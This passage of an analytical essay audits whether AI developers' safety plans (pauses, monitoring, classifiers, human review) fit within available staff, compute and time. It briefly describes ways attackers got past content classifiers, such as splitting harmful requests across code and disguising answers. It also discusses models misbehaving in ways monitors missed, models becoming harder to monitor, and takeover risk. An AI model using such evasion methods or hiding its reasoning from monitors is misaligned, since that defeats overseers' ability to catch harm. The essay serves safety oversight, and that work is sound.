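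Whether this is enough depends on how much research the handover requires, and the roadmap gives no figure. If it requires two years of research at today's pace, the company needs a lead of at least nine months when people do 30 percent of the work, or three months when they do 10 percent. If it requires ten years, the company needs at least 45 or 15 months, so the plan fails for every lead in the roadmap's range. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and it may be impossible to know until researchers have made more progress.

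The authors' own estimates of AI's help can serve as a check. They expect safety research to go about three times as fast, on average, during the stage before the pause, when AI would be multiplying the labour in AI research by between 3 and 15. For safety research, one of their estimates raises this factor to the power of 0.6, which turns 3 into 1.9 and 15 into 5.1. The average speedup of 3 is within the limit of 3.3 that applies if people do 30 percent of the work.

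The check is harder to pass at the pause. Larsen's 80 percent range for how much AI would speed up AI research by then is 5 to 100 times, and the same rule gives 2.6 to 16 times for safety research. At a 16-fold speed-up, people could do at most about 6 percent of the original work. An auditor should therefore reject any version of the plan that combines a speed-up this large with thorough human checking, unless someone shows that the checking takes very little time. Larsen calls his range pretty uncertain, and the authors expect safety research to lag further behind at that stage, so they may not intend that combination.

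New researchers who needed three months of training would be no help in a 73-day pause unless the company hired them beforehand. Compute is less likely to hold the research back. If the pause moved all the capability compute in Gan's baseline to safety, safety researchers would have 11 times as much compute. Under Gan's rule for safety learning, they would then learn 2.2 times as fast, up to the limit set by the human work.

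The roadmap has a gap but no contradiction. Greenblatt and Larsen deliberately leave the length of the pause open because they see it as a trade-off. Signs that the AI systems were deceiving people would justify a longer pause, and a rival close behind would justify a shorter one. They also suggest using AI to gain more time, for example by developing ways to verify an international agreement. They don't claim the plan ensures a high degree of safety, and they write that an AI takeover is arguably its most likely outcome. A later draft could narrow the gap by stating the shortest useful pause, the smallest acceptable reserve, and what the company should do if its lead is too short for both.

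### Following both plans at once

A company that adopted Amodei's waiting period alone would use up part of the lead that the roadmap needs. Suppose it starts with a six-month lead, and the 60-day wait shortens that lead by the full 126 days that Gould and Bostock estimate. The remaining 57 days allow a 46-day pause and an 11-day reserve, so the pause has room for two three-week rounds instead of six. Anthropic's 14-day wait would shorten the lead by 37 days, allowing a 117-day pause with room for five rounds.

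These figures probably overstate the loss. Gould and Bostock measured the delay until superintelligence, and some of that delay would come after the pause began. The company would also use the waits for safety testing, some of which it would otherwise have done during the pause.

Amodei's proposed law would solve much of the problem by making every frontier developer in the United States wait. The leading company could then keep most of its lead over the others. It would still lose time to any foreign rival that didn't wait, and a lead of four months or less could disappear before the pause began.

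## What the method cannot show

The audits of Amodei's law and the alignment roadmap estimated how much testing or research would fit into the available time, but they couldn't show whether the testing would find the dangers or the research would remove them. This is the method's most serious limit. Critics can also object that the inputs soon go out of date, that many are secret, and that auditors have too much freedom in choosing the rest.

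### A plan can pass and still be unsafe

A company can supply all the staff and compute its plan requires and still use methods that don't work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods. When staff began using it on a limited scale, it failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. An auditor could have correctly concluded beforehand that the company had enough compute and time for those tests.

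OpenAI used what it learned to write new tests and improve its monitoring. It checked the new monitor by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and the company judged everything it missed to be of low severity. But the company already knew about these failures, so the replay is weak evidence of whether the monitor would catch a new kind.

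Effectiveness is harder to model than cost partly because it depends on what attackers think of next. Anthropic could measure the cost of its first filters against dangerous requests by running them. The filters cut the success rate of attacks from 86 to 4.4 percent, but *Exstill* (2026), which reviews how several companies screen their traffic, notes that this result came from 10,000 synthetic attacks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that later testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could split a harmful request into pieces scattered through computer code, or have the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemical reagents food flavourings.

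Failures can also be correlated, like those of two reviewers who rely on the same AI summary, and even a small overlap matters. Suppose a plan has three checks that each miss 10 percent of harmful actions. If the misses are unrelated, one harmful action in 1,000 gets past all three. Now suppose each check still misses 10 percent, but 1 percent of harmful actions are of a kind that none of the checks can recognise. About 11 in 1,000 then get past all three. The checks cost the same in both cases, so the budget does not show the difference.

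Concealment makes the problem worse, because evaluators can count only the failures they find. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 harmful actions and evaluators later discover two of the ten it missed, its success rate looks like 98 percent instead of 90. In its safety report for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it extended monitoring to all outside use of the model with tools, at "significant compute cost", and that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. According to The Stack, the added difficulty goes together with Astra's ability to do tasks without first writing out its reasoning. OpenAI was therefore using more compute on monitoring while each check may have revealed less.

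An auditor can't fill this gap but can show how large it is by calculating how well a measure would have to work. The earlier illustration had 100 harmful sessions a day, or 36,500 a year. If the developer's goal is to miss no more than ten a year, its monitor and reviewers together must catch 99.97 percent. By the rule of three, showing that with 95 percent confidence would take about 11,000 independent test cases with no misses. The developer then has to produce that evidence or change the goal.

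A failed audit doesn't prove danger, since the measure that nobody has time for may be useless. But a measure can't protect anyone if nobody carries it out, and whoever wrote the plan presumably included this one because they thought it mattered.

### Falling costs and growing use

AI can reduce the labour and compute that oversight needs, so a contradiction found today may soon disappear. Anthropic's filters are the clearest measured case. Suppose a developer uses 45 percent of its compute to serve customers, as in Gan's baseline, and has 5 percent free. At the first filters' overhead of 23.7 percent, screening all customer traffic would take 10.7 percent of the developer's total compute, so the plan would fail because that is more than it has free. The redesigned filters would take less than half a percent of the total.

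The compute needed for filtering rose before it fell. Anthropic first combined its separate filters for questions and answers into one that reads both together. This more than halved successful attacks by human testers but needed 50 percent more compute. The cascade later reduced compute use because its first check adds very little, relying on internal activity that the model has to compute anyway. An auditor who had extrapolated from the combined filter would have expected compute use to rise.

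The cheaper system also seems to work better. It refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries in a month of real use, and attackers found one high-risk weakness in 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours. This is a counterexample to the general view in *Exstill* that each design choice "buys its saving with a loss elsewhere". OpenAI's Safety Reasoner fits that view better. It sometimes runs separately from the conversation to avoid delaying the answer, so a user can presumably see a harmful answer before the check is complete.

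The cost of monitoring agents may not fall as quickly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's new monitoring system starts with cheap checks on the model's internal activity and sends only possible problems to more expensive investigators. This technique saved Anthropic a lot, but OpenAI already uses it and still has an overhead of roughly 20 percent, which varies widely between workloads.

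The research group Epoch AI estimates in *The plunging price of thought* (2026) that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a five- to tenfold drop each year on tests of science, mathematics and programming. But it also found that running the leading models on such tests became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning.

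The effect on a monitoring bill therefore depends on which model does the monitoring:

next year's bill = this year's bill × growth in use × change in cost per check

If use triples and a model of today's ability is still good enough to be the monitor, the cost falls to 30 to 60 percent of its present level. If the monitor always has to be one of the leading models, the cost becomes 9 to 54 times as large. Price data can't show whether an older model can reliably monitor a newer one.

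Data from the payments company Ramp, reported by Fortune (2026), show that the price US businesses pay per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September. Part of that drop may come from businesses switching to cheaper models, since the share of usage going to frontier models also fell. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* cites figures from the software company Vercel showing that total spending rose 37 percent even though the average token became cheaper.

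Cheaper tokens alone also do not reduce monitoring overhead, because overhead is a ratio. If the monitor and the agents it watches both become ten times cheaper to run, the monitor still adds 20 percent to the cost of running the agents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If the overhead and the share of work monitored stayed constant, spending on monitoring would grow just as fast.

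A developer might reduce the total cost of safeguards by applying the expensive ones to fewer tasks. Gooen (2026) argues in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* that much of the benefit may come from protecting the less than 1 percent of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If a safeguard makes a task ten times as expensive, applying it to every task adds 900 percent to the total cost, but applying it to 1 percent of tasks adds only 9 percent, assuming those tasks are of average cost. An auditor who assumes a uniform overhead could therefore reject a workable plan. However, selective protection depends on identifying the risky tasks in advance, which is difficult if an agent can do harm during a task that looks routine.

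The technology changes quickly, which is a good reason to put a date and a condition on every result. A developer with 7 percent of its chips idle can monitor all its current work once the monitoring overhead falls below about 7.5 percent. That stays true as the technology improves. If the overhead started at 20 percent and halved every six months, it would reach that threshold in eight and a half months. The contradiction would be temporary, but it would still matter for a model due out in three months.

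### When developers don't have a safety budget

An audit assumes that a developer gets safety by spending limited staff, chips and time on it. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* discusses when developers behave this way. In the model it examines, a developer sacrifices some usefulness, such as speed of progress, and adopts the measures that reduce risk most for that sacrifice. People who want more safety can invent measures that sacrifice less usefulness or persuade the developer to sacrifice more.

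Redwood thinks this describes two situations well. In one, the developer shares safety advocates' concerns but is in a hurry, for instance because it thinks a rival catching up would be disastrous. In the other, the developer cares less about the risks but will make concessions up to a limit, perhaps because valuable employees might otherwise quit. If those employees choose the concessions, they will pick the ones that improve safety the most.

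The model fails when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff, because the developer then has reason to choose whatever satisfies them at the lowest cost. Suppose a developer has the budget for only one of two measures that use the same amount of compute. The first removes a tenth of the risk but is hard to explain, and the second removes a fiftieth but looks impressive. Either choice would pass the audit, although a developer with a true safety budget would choose the first and one under public pressure might well choose the second.

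Redwood doubts that a legal limit on risk would solve this in practice, even though the developer would then have to find the cheapest way of getting below it. It expects developers to impose yearly risks of AI takeover as high as 10 or 20 percent, which no regulator would knowingly allow. Redwood would therefore distrust an assessment showing that a company complied.

The best reply is that physical limits apply whatever the developer's motives are. Reviewing 1,000 cases a day takes the same number of people whether the company promised it out of conviction or for political reasons. Redwood's argument does affect the repairs an auditor suggests. If a company automates part of its alert review and frees 20 specialists, the auditor can't assume that they will move to the next most useful safety work, or stay in safety at all. Even a well-meaning developer's safety budget may change, since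 Redwood expects a reasonable company to spend more on safety as its own capability, and thus its room for manoeuvre, increases. An auditor should therefore test named activities as well as the total budget.

Redwood's warning applies to audits as well. A company under pressure to pass one will favour measures that are easy to count.

### Secret inputs and relabelled work

Outsiders rarely know how long reviewers spend on a case, how many specialists each team has, how much compute each safeguard uses, or how often reviewers miss something harmful. Even their estimates of spending are partly guesswork. Epoch AI relied on press reports for Anthropic in its breakdown of AI companies' costs and couldn't separate the cost of staff.

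Different companies' published compute figures may not be comparable. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic pays for the compute behind those sales, while OpenAI, at least before 2026, did not. Suppose each company uses 100 units of its own compute, six of them for safety, and its cloud partners use another 20 to serve its models. Safety's share is 5 percent for a company that counts its partners' compute and 6 percent for one that doesn't.

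*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and how well people oversee it. It rates how feasible each would be to collect and how sensitive the information is. Six would supply numbers that an audit needs.

| Measure | What an auditor would learn | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of compute | Compute for evaluations and other uses | Moderate to high | High |
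| Researchers by team | Supply of specialists | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Researchers' use of time | Hours spent checking AI's work | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | Which actions need a person | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Staged sabotage attempts | Share that oversight catches | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI's past work | What got through review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |

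Companies probably already track their compute closely, but publishing the figures would help competitors. Anthropic has published part of the first measure, its division of compute during one week in July. The last two measures bear most directly on whether oversight works and are among the hardest to collect.

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report some sensitive figures to governments in confidence, possibly as totals for the whole industry. An industry total would protect trade secrets but couldn't be used to test one company's plan. Assessors working inside a company could use the real figures and publish only the result, and OpenAI has set up a secure on-site environment for its assessors. Someone would still have to verify the figures because, as Chan and colleagues point out, companies might understate how much research they have automated, for fear of government intervention.

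A company can also meet a published safety target by relabeling existing work. If it devotes 6 percent of its research compute to safety and promises 10, it can reach the target by counting as safety another 4 percent that serves both safety and capability, without changing any project. Scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general ability, so a company can present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety.

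A fixed definition and a separate category for work with both purposes would make relabelling easier to spot. Targets for specific activities would also help, because a company can easily rename a research project but would have to falsify records to claim that people had read 50,000 flagged sessions when they had read 5,000. The company could still have people read the sessions carelessly, so planting test cases among them would be a useful check.

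### How much freedom the auditor has

With enough uncertainty, almost any plan is feasible for some set of inputs. In the earlier illustration with 20 million sessions and a flag rate of 1 percent, the company needed 125 reviewers. That number comes from four inputs, and if each could be half or double its estimate, the company might need as few as 8 reviewers or as many as 2,000. A company with 50 reviewers could find values within those ranges that let it pass the audit.

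An unfriendly auditor could do the opposite without making any unreasonable assumption. If a requirement is the product of ten inputs, raising each input by 20 percent makes the requirement about six times as large. A friendly auditor who instead divides each input by 1.2 cuts the requirement to about a sixth, so the two results differ by a factor of 38.

The auditor can limit this freedom by reporting one of three results:

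- The plan fails if it breaks a limit even when every input takes its most favourable defensible value.
- It passes if it stays within every limit even when every input takes its least favourable value.
- Otherwise the result is undetermined, and the auditor names the measurement that would do most to settle it.

In the reviewer example, a company with five reviewers fails and one with 2,000 passes. The company with 50 gets no verdict, but it could replace one of the four guesses with a measurement by timing a few hundred reviews. Many audits would be inconclusive like this at first, which would reflect what the auditor knows more accurately than a single number would.

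The auditor should also publish the inputs, and the reasons for choosing them, before running the calculation, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards to get a preferred answer. Publication also helps critics. In the hydropower dispute, readers could check both sides' claims because the plan's tables were public.

A second auditor could then turn the same plan into numbers without seeing the first auditor's work. If one arrives at 125 reviewers and the other at 400, comparing their calculations line by line shows which choice caused the difference. Agreement is weaker evidence if both relied on the same source, as the two estimates of the delay from Amodei's waiting period did.

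When a plan fails, the developer should decide which of the conflicting assumptions to revise. In the example with three teams and 100 specialists, the developer might answer that evaluation needs 30 people, not 50. This makes the developer responsible for a claim that others can check after the next release. Some developers will revise whichever assumption is hardest to check, so the auditor should ask for evidence for the new assumption and a date by which results will confirm it.

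### Safety cases and expert forecasts

A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument about the risk of a particular system. Aviation and nuclear power use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an aspirational "north star" for AI, because new and unexpected behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match those industries' rigour. Expert forecasting uses the judgements of knowledgeable people, or models built on those judgements, to estimate what is likely to happen and when.

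The three methods reveal different flaws. Suppose a plan promises to monitor every AI agent by reading its written reasoning.

| Method | A flaw it could reveal | A flaw it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Techno-economic audit | The monitoring needs more compute than the company has free | New models no longer write out all their reasoning |
| Safety case | The argument relies on reasoning that the model may not write out | The company lacks the staff to collect the evidence |
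| Expert forecast | Use of the agents will triple before new chips arrive | Two of the plan's promises already conflict |

Experts can also give a view on questions that nobody knows how to calculate. The Stack quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as believing that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He could not have reached that judgement by counting chips or reviewers. But if another expert disagreed, the two would have no calculation to check.

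The methods work better together. Forecasters can supply ranges for an audit's inputs, such as how fast use will grow or when monitoring will get cheaper. A safety case lists the evidence a company needs, and an auditor can work out what it would take to collect that evidence, for example the 3,000 harmful sessions needed to validate an automated reviewer. OpenAI believes companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If that becomes the rule, auditors will also have to count the staff and weeks needed to write and check those documents.
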